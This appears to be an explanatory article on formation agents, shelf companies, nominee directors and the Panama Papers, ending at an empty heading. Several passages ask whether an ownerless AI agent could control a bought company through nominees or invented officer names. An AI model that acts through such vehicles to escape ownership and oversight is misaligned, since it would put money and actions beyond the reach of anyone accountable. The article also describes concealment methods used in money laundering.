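# Nominee directors, shelf companies and formation agents, and whether an AI agent could act through a bought company

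## What are formation agents, shelf companies and nominee directors?

A company is a person that exists only in law, and people create one by registering it with a state. Many of them pay a formation agent, a business that registers companies for customers and often supplies addresses, directors and filings as well. Some agents also keep shelf companies, which are already registered and ready for buyers in a hurry. Some will provide a nominee, whose name goes on the company's papers in place of the real controller's. Most of this trade is lawful and much of it is cheap, but it has troubled money laundering investigators for decades. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because software lacks the legal standing that a company has.

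### Legal personality and limited liability

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties. Human beings are natural persons, and companies are the most familiar legal persons. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. The bundle commonly includes the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name, but it can vary, and a company lacks some of the rights of a human being. Legal systems have also given a form of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so something without a mind can be a legal person if a legal system decides to treat it as one.

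If a company rents a shop, the company is the tenant, so the lease continues even if the owner sells the company. If the rent stops, the landlord sues the company and collects from the company's money. The owner can lose what she put into the business but normally keeps her house, which lawyers call limited liability. Partners in a general partnership don't have this protection. *Unmasking Control* (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), a guide for the International Monetary Fund, explains that they are jointly liable for the partnership's debts.

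The protection comes with conditions. The Law Commission notes that, under English law, a company must register with the state, disclose its directors and the "people with significant control" over it, and file accounts every year. Limited liability covers only the company's debts, so an owner who commits fraud through a company is still liable for it.

### Who does what in a company

The same few roles come up whenever anyone asks who is behind a company, and an invented example can illustrate them. Plover Lane LLC, registered in Wyoming, exists to own one flat and rent it out. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible US form of company governed largely by a private agreement among the people involved.

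Ruth is the LLC's member, the term for an owner of an LLC (in a company with shares, she would be a shareholder). Karim is its manager, the equivalent of a director. He signs the lease and gives the bank its instructions. Jo is the registered agent, the person at a local address who receives legal papers for the company. If the tenant sues, Jo receives the claim, but doesn't need to know anything else about the flat. Elena put up the money, takes the rent, and tells Ruth and Karim what to do. She is the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever appears on its papers.

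In most small companies, one person fills nearly all of these roles. Elena has divided them up, and the people named on paper are nominees. A nominee director is formally a company's director but acts on someone else's instructions, as Karim does as manager. A nominee shareholder is a person or firm that holds shares in its own name for someone else, which is roughly Ruth's position. Elena keeps control through private documents, such as a power of attorney.

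According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *With sharp rise in incorporations, Wyoming cements reputation as US secrecy haven*, the state collects no information about who owns the companies that register there, so it would not learn Elena's name from the registration.

Berkhout and Fernando insist that a beneficial owner is always a human being. A company can own another company, which can own a third, but none of them is a beneficial owner, so anyone looking for one has to follow the chain until it reaches a person. Someone who directs a company's decisions can qualify without holding any shares.

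### What formation agents sell

*A Little House of Secrets on the Great Plains* (Carr and Grow, 2011), a Reuters investigation, is the best-known description of the trade in the United States. Carr and Grow visited a 1,700-square-foot brick house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, the headquarters of a formation agent called Wyoming Corporate Services. Numbered mailboxes covered the walls of the main room, and more than 2,000 companies had their registered address at the house. On its website, the agent described a corporation as a legal person that can serve as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy", and promised customers control without accountability. This overstates the law, for the reason given above about fraud, but it probably describes what some customers hoped to buy.

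The firm would form a company, help open a bank account, add a lawyer to the board so the company could invoke attorney-client privilege, and appoint stand-in officers up to chief executive. The firm's founder was himself a director, president or principal of at least 41 companies at the address. Wyoming officials told Reuters that the business operated legally, and court records showed no lawsuits or sanctions against him or his formation firms, though some of their clients had been in serious trouble. The trade has grown a great deal since. ICIJ's *Millions in COVID relief funds went to shadowy companies* is about a single Wyoming storefront that hundreds of thousands of firms used as an address.

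What a customer gets is often a shell company, meaning one with no staff or trade of its own, which people use to hold assets, accounts or contracts. The word describes what the company lacks and implies nothing about motive. FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) separates shells from front companies, which do carry on a working business and use it to disguise illicit money. (The FATF, or Financial Action Task Force, is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering; the Egmont Group is a network of national financial intelligence units.)

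A shelf company is one that an agent forms and leaves unused, to sell later with an older formation date. Carr and Grow found that Wyoming Corporate Services was offering more than 700 of them in 37 states. Some shelf companies on the US market came with a bank account, a credit history and past tax returns.

Older shelf companies were priced higher. In June 2011, an LLC that the firm had formed the month before cost $645, and a company dating from December 2004 cost $5,995. A Delaware agent asked $10,000 for an LLC from 1997. These are old asking prices, so they are a better guide to how price rises with age than to what a buyer would pay now.

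A new company costs far less. Companies House, the UK's company register, has charged £100 since 1 February 2026 to form one online, or £156 to form one the same day. In *Companies House fees are increasing from 1 February 2026*, the formation agent 1st Formations advertised a basic package for £2.99 and a "Privacy Package" for £17.99, both on top of that fee. Forming a company can cost more elsewhere. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman write that a shell usually costs less than a few thousand dollars and takes days or even hours to set up.

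### Lawful uses and abuses

Many respectable businesses use shell companies, which do nothing themselves. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* is otherwise critical of the trade, but it describes shells as usually legitimate, serving as holding companies, limiting liability, and giving the partners in a joint venture a neutral vehicle. Carr and Grow add that a business may use a shell to protect a trade secret, and that a politician may put a home in a company's name to make it harder for people who mean harm to find.

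Findley and his co-authors object specifically to anonymity, for which they see few if any legitimate business purposes. I think the politician's house is mostly not a counterexample, although it looks like one.

A company can keep its owner's name off public documents while its formation agent has a copy of the owner's passport on file, just as someone can hide an address from strangers without hiding it from the police.

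The case for shelf companies is weaker. Speed was once a good reason to buy one, and may still be where registration is slow, but in Britain same-day formation costs £156, so speed is little reason to buy one there. The main remaining reason is the company's age. A sales director at the Delaware agent told Carr and Grow that a customer signing a large contract may not want the company to look newly formed. Buying a company for this reason is lawful, and the buyer may have a sound business, but the older date still encourages the other party to infer a track record that the company does not have.

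Of the three, nominees vary the most. *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, which the FATF issued in March 2023, places them on a spectrum. At one end, a director sits on the board of a listed company to represent a group of shareholders, or to bring expertise that the board lacks, and exercises real judgement. Banks and brokers routinely hold shares in their own names for clients. The guidance also gives "resident director" as another name for a nominee director. Some countries, including Singapore, require every company to have a director who lives there, so foreign founders commonly hire a local nominee to meet the requirement. Open Ownership, though it advocates transparency, accepts in *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* that many nominee arrangements have legitimate business purposes.

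At the other extreme, the nominee knows nothing about the company and controls nothing in it, which the FATF calls a "signature for sale". Findley and colleagues describe Lu Zhang, a cook at a Burger King in Auckland, who became the director of scores of companies. A formation agent paid her fifteen dollars for each set of documents she signed. In December 2009 Thai forces seized a cargo plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran, and she was the sole director of the company that had hired it. A New Zealand court convicted her of giving a false address but soon released her, because she plainly knew nothing of any other crime. The people behind the shipment were still unknown when their book came out.

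We can't tell from cases like hers how typical she is. The FATF and Egmont Group chose 106 cases in which someone was concealing ownership and found nominees in a large majority of them. Because they chose only such cases, their finding can't be used to estimate what share of nominees work for people concealing ownership. They also acknowledged that appointing a nominee is lawful in most countries, but doubted whether the practice is worth its risks.

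The main safeguard is the customer check, often called "know your customer". Banks, and in some countries formation agents, must identify their customers and the people behind them. According to Findley and colleagues' summary of FATF standards, a formation agent should obtain certified proof of identity and be able to say promptly who truly owns a company it has set up.

### AI agents without an owner

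Developers build AI agents to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input. In the Law Commission's example, a person says they want a holiday and gives a budget, and the agent chooses a destination, finds a room and books the flights. The contracting parties are fairly easy to identify in that case because the traveller is buying from an airline through software.

An ownerless AI agent is an AI system that acts over long periods with no person or organisation that owns, directs or answers for it. Working unsupervised does not make an agent ownerless. A bank's trading program may run all night unwatched, but the bank still owns it and answers for its losses. An agent might become ownerless if, for example, the only person responsible for it died and it went on earning enough to pay for its own computing.

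No jurisdiction treats software as a legal person, so an AI agent cannot own property, be a party to a contract or be sued. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), a news report on the Law Commission's paper, calls extending legal personality to AI unprecedented. The nearest things to exceptions date from 2017, when Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia and a district of Tokyo granted an AI system "residency". The Law Commission notes that some commentators attribute both to publicity. An AI agent might move money in practice if it held the password to an account or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, but a court would have to identify somebody else as the money's owner.

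A company has the legal capacities that an AI agent lacks. If Karim, the manager of Plover Lane LLC, took his instructions by email from an AI agent instead of from Elena, the company would still own the flat and lease it to the tenant. Karim and the tenant might not notice any difference.

The legal definitions fit an AI agent less well. Under the FATF's definitions, whoever instructs a nominee is an individual or a legal person, and the beneficial owner is a human being, so an AI agent cannot be either. A bank's form asking for the beneficial owner would have no box for it, and a lawyer might well conclude that Ruth owns the company herself, since she now holds her interest for nobody the law recognises. US lawyers have argued over whether an LLC could continue without Ruth, with no member at all. Software also cannot be a party to a sale, so a formation agent that sold a shelf company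 to an AI agent would have sold it either to nobody or to whichever human being had let the agent use their name.

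## How does a stand-in director work, and what did the Panama Papers show?

Karim, the manager of Plover Lane LLC, has the legal power to sell the company's flat and empty its bank account. Elena, who put up the money, has to stop him from using that power against her and be able to use it herself without her name appearing anywhere public. Formation agents deal with both problems by having nominees sign a few private papers, which nobody files with the state.

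### The private papers

ICIJ's *How the nominee trick works*, part of a series on nominees that began in November 2012, quotes documents that real nominees signed. The system it describes developed around the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a small Caribbean territory where foreigners register a very large number of companies.

In a nominee agreement, sometimes called a nominee director declaration, the director promises to do only what the real owner says. Ian Taylor signed one in 2010 for Brad Land Limited, promising to "only act upon instruction from the beneficial owners". In return, the nominee usually gets an indemnity, a promise to cover any loss or legal cost that comes from the job. ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies* adds that the founding documents of offshore companies often contain clauses shielding nominees from financial liability if someone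 sues the company. If Elena gave Karim an indemnity, a creditor could still sue him, and he could then claim the money back from her. That right is worth little if he has never met her and doesn't know where she lives.

A general power of attorney gives the director's powers back to the owner. In 2005, a nominee in Nevis signed one for a BVI company whose owner lived in Moscow. It allowed the owner to open and operate any bank account, make all contracts, and collect debts and rents. With a similar document, Elena could sign the tenant's lease herself on behalf of Plover Lane, without telling Karim.

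Karim would also sign an undated resignation letter on his first day. Whoever holds the letter can remove him by filling in a date. Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers, routinely kept such letters on file so that it could replace a nominee at any moment, according to the Miami Herald's *Did this Panama Papers housekeeper really direct a North Korean arms deal?*. The letter may also suit the nominee, because he can claim to have left before the trouble started, though ICIJ doubts that this works. Two London flatmates who were nominee directors of more than 200 Russian companies told ICIJ that they had signed the resignation letters but neither of the other papers.

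The declaration of trust covers ownership. Ruth holds the membership of Plover Lane in her own name but declares that she holds it for Elena. She promises to vote as Elena directs, pass on any profits, and transfer the membership whenever Elena asks. A nominee shareholder often signs a blank transfer form at the same time, so that the owner can complete the transfer without her. English lawyers say that Ruth has the legal title and Elena the beneficial interest. If Ruth sold the membership and kept the money, a court would side with Elena, but Elena would have to go to court and produce the declaration, which would reveal her ownership. This may be one reason clients like nominees who know too little to steal from them.

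Professional nominee services use all this paperwork, but a controller who uses a cousin or an employee instead may write nothing down. *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* still treats the cousin as a nominee.

### What a register and a bank can see

Someone who looks up a company like this on a register that lists directors and shareholders will find Karim and Ruth. Both entries are correct, since Karim is the director and Ruth holds the shares. In England, the Companies Act 2006 forbids a company to enter notice of a trust in its list of shareholders, and the registrar may not accept such a notice. The separate British duty to disclose "people with significant control" exists partly to fill this gap.

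The FATF requires countries to do at least one of three things: make nominees disclose their status and who instructs them, license nominees, or ban their use.

A bank is better placed than a register to find out about Elena, because somebody has to operate the account. If she operates it herself, she has to show the bank her power of attorney and her passport. She can avoid this by having Karim run the account on her emailed instructions. The bank should still ask Karim who the beneficial owner is, but it depends heavily on his answer.

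Mossack Fonseca sold at least one client the use of a fake owner. ICIJ's *Panamanian Law Firm Is Gatekeeper To Vast Flow of Murky Offshore Secrets* describes a financial-advice author from New York who was hiding $1 million from the US tax authorities. The firm supplied a "natural person nominee", a man who worked for it and posed as the owner of the author's investment account at HSBC in Guernsey. Mossack Fonseca told ICIJ that it did not provide such services to deceive banks.

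The firm gave a similar answer to an investigator. In 2011 the head of the BVI's Financial Investigation Agency asked who was behind a company called Fincom Trade. An officer of the firm replied that the beneficial owner was Nesita Manceau of Port Vila, Vanuatu. The Miami Herald found that Manceau was a former housekeeper who sat on the boards of scores of companies and signed what people gave her. Under the FATF's definitions, being a nominee director never makes someone the beneficial owner. The firm had named a nominee where the rules require the name of the person behind the nominee.

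### What the law expects of a nominee

Company law in most countries gives a nominee like Karim the same duties as any other director, even if he believes he has sold only his signature. The Companies Act 2006 requires a director to use independent judgement and take reasonable care, and it makes no exception for paid nominees. A director may follow limits in the company's constitution or in an agreement that the company itself has made, but Karim's private promise to obey Elena is neither. If he tells a court that he only signed and didn't know what the company was doing, he comes close to admitting that he failed to take care. American LLCs are more flexible. Delaware lets the members reduce a manager's duties by agreement, or remove them altogether, except for a basic obligation of good faith and fair dealing.

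Courts rarely get the chance to apply these rules. Lu Zhang, the Burger King cook, pleaded guilty in 2010 only to making false statements on company registration forms. She received no penalty, and no court ruled on whether she had neglected her duties as a director.

Robert Palmer of Global Witness, a group that investigates corruption, told the Miami Herald that nominees escape prosecution because they are such sad figures and clearly not the masterminds. He thought a few prosecutions would make the job much less attractive.

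Distance also protects nominees. Jason Sharman, a co-author of *Global Shell Games*, told ICIJ that offshore jurisdictions take a relaxed view of nominees' duties, particularly when the nominee lives elsewhere, and that onshore authorities are very unlikely to bother to extradite one. Some nominees seem to have planned around this. ICIJ noticed that the bolder ones lived in Vanuatu or Nevis and avoided the BVI, where their companies were, because a resident there could in theory face claims from creditors. This suggests they knew their signatures carried some legal risk.

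The history of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 inhabitants, also suggests that nominees respond to the law mainly by moving. At the height of the trade, the islanders held 15,000 directorships between them, according to the BBC. The British government cracked down in the late 1990s, and many of the nominees moved to Cyprus, Mauritius, Ireland or the United Arab Emirates and carried on. The Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012) reported that journalists had found 28 nominees, most of them British, fronting more than 21,500 companies, long after the government believed it had ended the practice.

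### How a shelf company changes hands

Nominees also have a fairly innocent use in staffing shelf companies until someone buys them. A company generally needs a director and a shareholder from its first day, so the formation agent supplies both. FATF and the Egmont Group therefore mention inactive shareholders and directors in their definition of a shelf company.

When the company is sold, the agent's nominee shareholder signs a transfer form, and the company adds the buyer to its list of shareholders. The agent's director appoints the buyer's chosen replacement, then resigns. Someone notifies the register of the new director, usually of a new address, and perhaps of a new name. With an LLC, the seller assigns the membership and the buyer adopts a new operating agreement, the private contract that governs the LLC. Wyoming keeps no list of members, so this part of the sale may not appear in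 the state's records.

A company remains the same legal person when it is sold. It keeps its formation date, which is what buyers of old companies pay for, but it also keeps any debts. The buyer therefore has to trust the formation agent's word that the company never traded.

Age gives the company no extra legal powers, so an old incorporation date is useful only for what other people infer from it. Someone who reads the whole file at Companies House might see years of dormant accounts, then a new director, a new address and a new name in the same week. An old date is most convincing to people who don't check much, or in places that publish little about companies.

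A buyer can even avoid the change of director by keeping the agent's staff on as nominees. Bearer shares once made the transfer simpler still, because whoever held the paper certificate owned the company and the seller only had to hand it over. ICIJ found that Mossack Fonseca moved its bearer-share business to Panama when the BVI restricted the shares in 2005. Under current FATF standards, countries should allow no new bearer shares and should have existing ones converted or lodged with a regulated custodian.

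ICIJ reported that Mossack Fonseca also regularly offered to backdate documents, and that in 2007 its employees exchanged emails about charging $8.75 for each month further back. At that rate, backdating a document by ten years would have cost $1,050. A shelf company's incorporation date, by contrast, is genuine. The firm said in its defence that backdating was common and accepted in the industry and sometimes reflected a decision made before it was written down. It denied that the aim was to hide unlawful acts.

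### Mossack Fonseca and its nominees

Jürgen Mossack and Ramón Fonseca merged their law practices in Panama in 1986 and began forming companies wholesale. Their firm billed more than $42 million in 2013, and by 2016 it had more than 500 employees and collaborators in over 40 offices. A confidential source passed the firm's internal files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which shared them with ICIJ and other news organisations. They published the first stories on 3 April 2016.

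The Panama Papers consisted of 11.5 million records from 1977 to the end of 2015, with information on 214,488 offshore entities. More than 113,000 of these were British Virgin Islands companies.

Politicians and film stars got most of the attention in the Panama Papers, but the files are more useful for studying formation agents because they also cover ordinary companies. Earlier investigators had mostly started with a crime and worked back to a nominee, which is a poor way to learn what nominees normally do. The leak exposed much of one formation agent's working record, including clients whom nobody suspected of anything. The files cover only that agent, which ICIJ counted among the five largest in the business, and its practices may have been better or worse than those of its rivals.

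Mossack Fonseca's busiest nominees were its own staff. Leticia Montoya had sat on the boards of 10,969 companies over the years, by the Miami Herald's count. Francis Perez had been a director of 10,544 and Katia Solano of 5,296. Montoya earned $900 a month at the end of 2015 and lived in a working-class district outside Panama City where the water supply was unreliable. If all her companies had been active at once, she would have had about eleven minutes a year for each, working forty hours a week.

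The firm earned far more from Montoya's name than it paid her. Panamá América's *Mossack Fonseca* reported that the firm charged $150 a year per company for nominee directors. Italo Antinori, a Panamanian lawyer, calculated from this that Montoya brought in about $1.5 million a year. That is probably too high, because he multiplied the fee by every company she had ever appeared in, a total built up over decades. But even a tenth of his figure would be many times her salary.

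Such a nominee is useful partly because she knows nothing she could reveal. Jack Blum, a Washington lawyer who spent decades investigating money laundering, told the Miami Herald that you could waterboard these directors and still not get the owner's name. ICIJ found that another formation firm in Panama promised clients that its nominees would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation".

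These directors still had real legal powers, as the case of Feberion Inc. shows. Mossack Fonseca set up this Panamanian company 16 months after robbers took nearly 7,000 gold bars from a warehouse at Heathrow Airport in 1983, and Jürgen Mossack was one of its three nominee directors. According to the firm's records, the man behind the company was Gordon Parry, who laundered money for the robbers. In a 1986 memo, Mossack wrote that the company was apparently involved in managing money from the theft. British police later obtained the two certificates that controlled Feberion, but Mossack Fonseca then arranged for the company to issue 98 new shares. ICIJ concluded that this appears to have taken control away from the police. A spokesman for the firm said it was entirely false that it had helped to shield the proceeds, and that Mossack had never had any dealings with Parry.

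Malchus Boncamper, an accountant on St Kitts, was the nominee director of 30 of Mossack Fonseca's companies when he pleaded guilty in a US court in 2011 to laundering money for fraudsters. The firm told its offices to replace him and to backdate the records, in some cases by a decade, to make it look as if he had left long before.

### Banks, lawyers and the missing owners

Mossack Fonseca rarely dealt with the people who ended up with its companies. Its customers were usually banks, law firms or accountants ordering companies for their own clients. ICIJ counted more than 14,000 of these intermediaries in the files, of which more than 500 were banks or their subsidiaries and branches. Banks had set up nearly 15,600 companies through the firm, about 7 per cent of the entities in the leak. HSBC and its affiliates had created more than 2,300 of these, and UBS more than 1,100.

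This chain let everyone assume that somebody else had done the customer checks. Mossack Fonseca said that its true clients were the intermediaries, who added a layer of oversight and in most cases had the duty to vet the owner. The law partly supported this position. EuroLatam Lex's *Panama Papers* explains that BVI rules at the time let a formation agent rely on banks and law firms abroad to check who the owners were. UBS told ICIJ that it knew the owners of all the companies it was asked to work with. HSBC said that the allegations were historical and came before its reforms.

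An internal audit in 2015 found that the firm knew the real owners of 204 of the 14,086 companies it had incorporated in the Seychelles, or about one in seventy. The BVI authorities had already fined it $37,500 for failing to properly screen a company owned by a son of Hosni Mubarak, the former president of Egypt. The firm had missed the connection even after both men faced corruption charges.

A second leak, which ICIJ and its partners published in 2018, covered the firm's last two years. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* reports that the firm's employees started trying to find out who owned the companies after they discovered the first breach in March 2016. Two months later they still could not identify the owners of more than 70 per cent of 28,500 active companies in the BVI and 75 per cent of 10,500 in Panama, or roughly 28,000 companies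 in total. Shortly before the first stories came out, the firm had told ICIJ that its checks on clients often exceeded the existing rules.

Even when the firm didn't know who owned a company, a private banker in Geneva may have had the owner's passport on file, and in many cases probably did. But some intermediaries had lost track as well. Nicole Didi, a Swiss wealth adviser who acted for 80 of the firm's companies, wrote to the firm in March 2017, in capital letters, that the client had disappeared and she could no longer find him.

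The firm's lawyer, Guillermina McDonald, replied that the firm had always known what it was required to know, because its clients were the professionals, not the end-users. But one of the firm's directors wrote in an internal email that relying on certain third parties in this way was a grey area that "could be considered a breach" of Seychelles law. Auditors in the Seychelles later found that the firm's local office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations.

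The missing ownership records are better evidence about formation agents than any individual scandal in the Panama Papers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's email experiments, described in the next section, tested whether agents would demand identification from a new customer. The second leak shows that one very large agent, after decades in business, did not have the owner's identity on file for most of its active companies in its two main jurisdictions.

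### The end of the firm

Mossack Fonseca cut its fees and offered some customers new names for their companies. Banks began refusing to process payments to it. Mossack and Fonseca spent several months in jail in 2017 on money laundering charges, which they denied, and the firm closed for good about a year after their release.

Many of the firm's customers switched to another supplier. Some went to formation agents in Guernsey, Cyprus or elsewhere in the BVI. In Panama, the firm itself passed clients to Orbis Legal Services, which had hired some of the firm's staff.

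Panama tried the case in April 2024. Ramón Fonseca died in May, and in June Judge Baloísa Marquínez acquitted all 28 people accused of money laundering, including Jürgen Mossack. She found that investigators had not properly preserved the chain of custody for data from the firm's servers, and that the other evidence was not enough to prove guilt.

The founders had always compared themselves to a car factory, which is not to blame if someone uses one of its cars in a robbery. The court in Panama acquitted the founders of this firm, the best-documented formation agent in history, because of the evidence and did not endorse their argument. The acquittals do not affect the figures for nominees and missing owners, which come from the firm's own records and would matter even if every client had been honest.

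### Two smaller formation agents

Wyoming Corporate Services, the firm in the brick house in Cheyenne, sold much the same services on a smaller scale. Its founder held posts in at least 41 companies, few enough that one person could conceivably keep track of them. He told Reuters that people can use companies for good or ill, and that his firm cooperated with law enforcement.

GT Group, registered in Vanuatu, was harder to investigate because it put one nominee behind another. Geoffrey Taylor, an expatriate Briton, used it to register about 2,500 offshore companies. He was known to pay his nominees 20 New Zealand dollars, then about $13.50.

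One of his companies was SP Trading, the one behind the North Korean arms flight. Its director was Lu Zhang, and its sole owner was another company, VicAm (Auckland), whose director was Nesita Manceau. Manceau's former husband told the Miami Herald that she had once been Taylor's house girl and had no more than six years of schooling.

A firm in the United Arab Emirates owned the plane. A Georgian firm operated it and leased it to SP Trading, which chartered it to a company in Hong Kong.

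Manceau had no trouble with the law and continued until 2013 to direct companies that Mossack Fonseca registered. An employee in Mossack Fonseca's Prague office had assured headquarters that Taylor and GT Group were "genuine and clean partners". Miami Herald reporters could not find Taylor to ask him about it.

### Officers who may not exist

Montoya, Manceau and Zhang knew nothing about their companies, but they were real people who had signed papers. It is less clear whether Stan Gorin and Erik Vanagels were. Their names appeared on hundreds of companies around the world, including two behind the owner of a ship that pirates captured in 2008 with 33 tanks on board. In 2011 a Ukrainian television journalist found Gorin, an insurance broker in Riga, who said he knew nothing about the companies. He told ICIJ the same. If that was true, somebody had been using his name for years without his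 permission. A woman who said she knew Vanagels described him as half blind and living on the streets of Riga, but neither the journalist nor ICIJ could find him.

Registered Agents Inc. may have gone further and invented its people. The firm forms companies across the United States and has a storefront office at 30 North Gould Street in Sheridan, Wyoming. ICIJ found that more than 266,000 companies used that address to incorporate between 2019 and 2024, over 40 per cent of all new incorporations in the state.

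In 2022 reporters from ICIJ and *The Washington Post* tried to find the firm's president, Bill Havre. Its website described him as a longtime Wyoming resident who had grown up on a ranch. According to ICIJ's *The gatekeepers who help open America to oligarchs and scammers*, the reporters searched public records across the country, including voter rolls and property registers, and found nobody of that name. Women working at the Sheridan office told them that Havre was the "assistant secretary" but refused to say more. After the reporters' inquiries, the firm removed his name from its website, and its lawyer said the change followed an internal audit.

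*Wired* reported in 2024, citing several former employees, that Registered Agents routinely listed fictional people on corporate filings. Six allegedly fake names appeared as officers of 887 businesses at the Sheridan address. The firm called *Wired*'s claims "patently wrong" and did not elaborate.

One of the six names, Riley Park, was the only representative on the first filing of a company called the Alo Group. The company then named a president, "Syed B", whom ICIJ could not identify either. A few months later it obtained $531,562 in federal pandemic relief to pay 36 employees. ICIJ could not establish whether it was a legitimate business. It had no public profile and used a disposable email address, and Wyoming dissolved it in 2022 for failing to file its annual statement. Registered Agents said that it had only been the Alo Group's registered agent and had no insight into its business.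 It also said that people mistake its name on a filing for control of the company, and that the contact details it collects help the police to find owners. ICIJ did not suggest that customers knew about any invented names on their forms.

Finding little about a person does not prove that the person is fictional. Lovette Dobson's name is on about 70,000 American business filings, but she has almost no public profile, so a reporter wondered whether she existed. Inc.'s *The mystery woman who's started 70,000 businesses* ends with him talking to her on the phone in Houston. The evidence that Riley Park is fictional is stronger because it comes from former employees who described the practice, but the firm disputes it.

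If the employees were right, Wyoming's register accepted hundreds of filings that named officers who did not exist. Riley Park, for one, would have been unable to grant a power of attorney or accept an indemnity, as nominees usually do, or to owe anyone a duty of care, and a creditor could not have sued Park. An LLC can operate without these arrangements because its owner's control comes from the membership and the operating agreement, so an invented officer only has to supply a name for the form.

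This is the part of the story most relevant to an ownerless AI agent, but it shows only that a false name could get past a register that did not ask for proof of identity. Human employees filed the forms, and nobody has suggested that the directors listed under false names ever made a decision. An AI agent could make decisions, but it would still need a name for the form, and an invented one would work only where nobody checked.

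The local agent is harder to do without. Insurance Journal's *How Cybercriminals Are Using Wyoming Shell Companies for Global Hacks* (2023) points out that three foreign owners of Wyoming LLCs could not have set them up from abroad without registered agents.

Wyoming can act against false filings once somebody points them out. In May 2024 the state moved to dissolve Culture Box, Next Nets and Blackish Tech, three LLCs that the FBI had linked to North Korea. They had filed false and fraudulent information, according to *Secretary of State's Office Takes Administrative Action Against Fraudulent Filings* (Wyoming Secretary of State's Office, 2024). *Chuck Gray Strips North Korean Businesses Of Wyoming Licenses* (Cowboy State Daily, 2024) reported that all three had registered through Registered Agents Inc.

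The argument over the names continues. Lodewyk (2026) reported in *Who is Riley Park?* that the police in Sheridan now get so many calls about scams tied to LLCs that they automatically refer complaints to the state's attorney general. Wyoming lawmakers were due to consider new safeguards against fraud on 11 December 2026.

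## How easily can a stranger buy an untraceable company and bank it?

Mossack Fonseca mostly sold to banks and lawyers it already dealt with, so its files show little about what an ordinary formation agent asks of a stranger. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tried to find out by emailing thousands of agents while posing as new customers. They sent the first round of emails in about 2010 to 2012 and the second in 2020 and 2021. In a separate experiment, they asked banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies, because a shell company is far more useful with a bank account.

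### Twenty-one invented consultants

Many countries let anyone form and sell companies without a licence, so nobody has a full list of formation agents. Findley and colleagues made their own list by searching Google for "company formation", "business law" and similar phrases for every country. Nearly half of the firms they found were American. In their book, they count 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. Their 2012 report on the same experiment has ten more emails and two more firms, and a later paper has only 7,146 emails, but the percentages barely differ.

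The researchers wrote every email as one of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company to cut his taxes and limit his liability, and cared about confidentiality. He asked what it would cost and, in nearly every version of the email, which identity documents he would have to send. The researchers gave the consultants the most common male names in their supposed countries, and added a couple of mistakes to the emails if English was not the main language there. For example, "Lennart Andersson", a Swede, ran his business with "two associate".

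As in a drug trial, some firms got what the researchers called the placebo, a neutral email from a consultant in one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption. Others heard from a government procurement consultant in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea. A third version came from a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. International guidelines list each feature of the second and third emails as a warning sign. In other versions, the consultant quoted the FATF's rule on identification, mentioned penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

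Each firm received a version at random, so careful and careless firms should have been spread evenly across the versions. If one version drew more careful replies than another, the wording was the likely cause.

The researchers sent all the emails from the United States but used proxy servers to make them appear to come from Europe or East Asia. They wrote again to firms that had not replied after about a week, and repeated the question about documents if a reply ignored it. Two people classified each reply separately, and a senior researcher settled any disagreement.

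A reply counted as compliant if the formation agent asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, meaning a copy that a notary or similar official had checked against the original. It was partially compliant if the agent asked for identification but didn't insist on certification, and non-compliant if the agent offered to form the company without any identity documents. Refusals and silence were the other two categories.

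### What the agents asked for

About six in ten emails to formation agents got no answer. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in the chapter *Overall compliance, tax havens, OECD and developing countries* that 22.1 per cent of the agents who did reply asked for no photo identification. Including that group, 48.2 per cent did not require certified documents. The rest split about evenly between agents who required certified documents and agents who refused the business. Excluding refusals, three in ten offers to form a company came with no request for photo identification.

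Some of the replies showed little concern. One American agent told a customer with the terrorism profile that it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25. In an earlier exercise, another firm described its confidentiality policy as "no information is taken, so none can be given". Some agents refused emphatically. One assumed that the email was a fraud and told the sender he would die poor and sad.

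Firms' failure to reply is harder to interpret. Ignoring a suspicious email in effect turns the customer away, so if most of the silent firms were being careful, the system would work much better than the replies suggest. Findley and colleagues checked by sending these firms a harmless note asking whether they were still in business and taking customers. Over 90 per cent didn't answer that either. Most of the silence therefore had nothing to do with risk, but some of it did. Outside the main American sample, 45 per cent of the neutral emails went unanswered, against 58 per cent of the terrorism emails. Firms received one or the other at random, so the difference must largely be deliberate.

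The corruption profile made almost no difference to the chance of getting an anonymous company. In the international sample, 8.7 per cent of neutral emails and 8.9 per cent of corruption emails brought an offer that required no identification. Requests for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 15.2 per cent. The researchers suspect that scrupulous firms stopped replying when they saw the risk, while the others carried on as before. The terrorism profile reduced offers without identification from 8.7 to 5.4 per cent internationally and from 11.1 to 5.7 per cent in the United States.

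Quoting the FATF's rule had no clear effect, so ignorance of the rule is probably not the main problem. When the customer mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, offers without identification from American agents fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent.

Findley and colleagues also concluded that a significant proportion of agents "can be bribed to flout international rules". Their figures don't really support this. When the customer offered a premium for confidentiality, fewer agents asked for certified documents (14.2 per cent instead of 18.9), but fewer also offered a company with no identification (6.0 per cent instead of 8.7, a difference that was not statistically significant). The main increase was in agents who didn't reply, which looks at least as much like suspicion as greed.

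### Rich countries and tax havens

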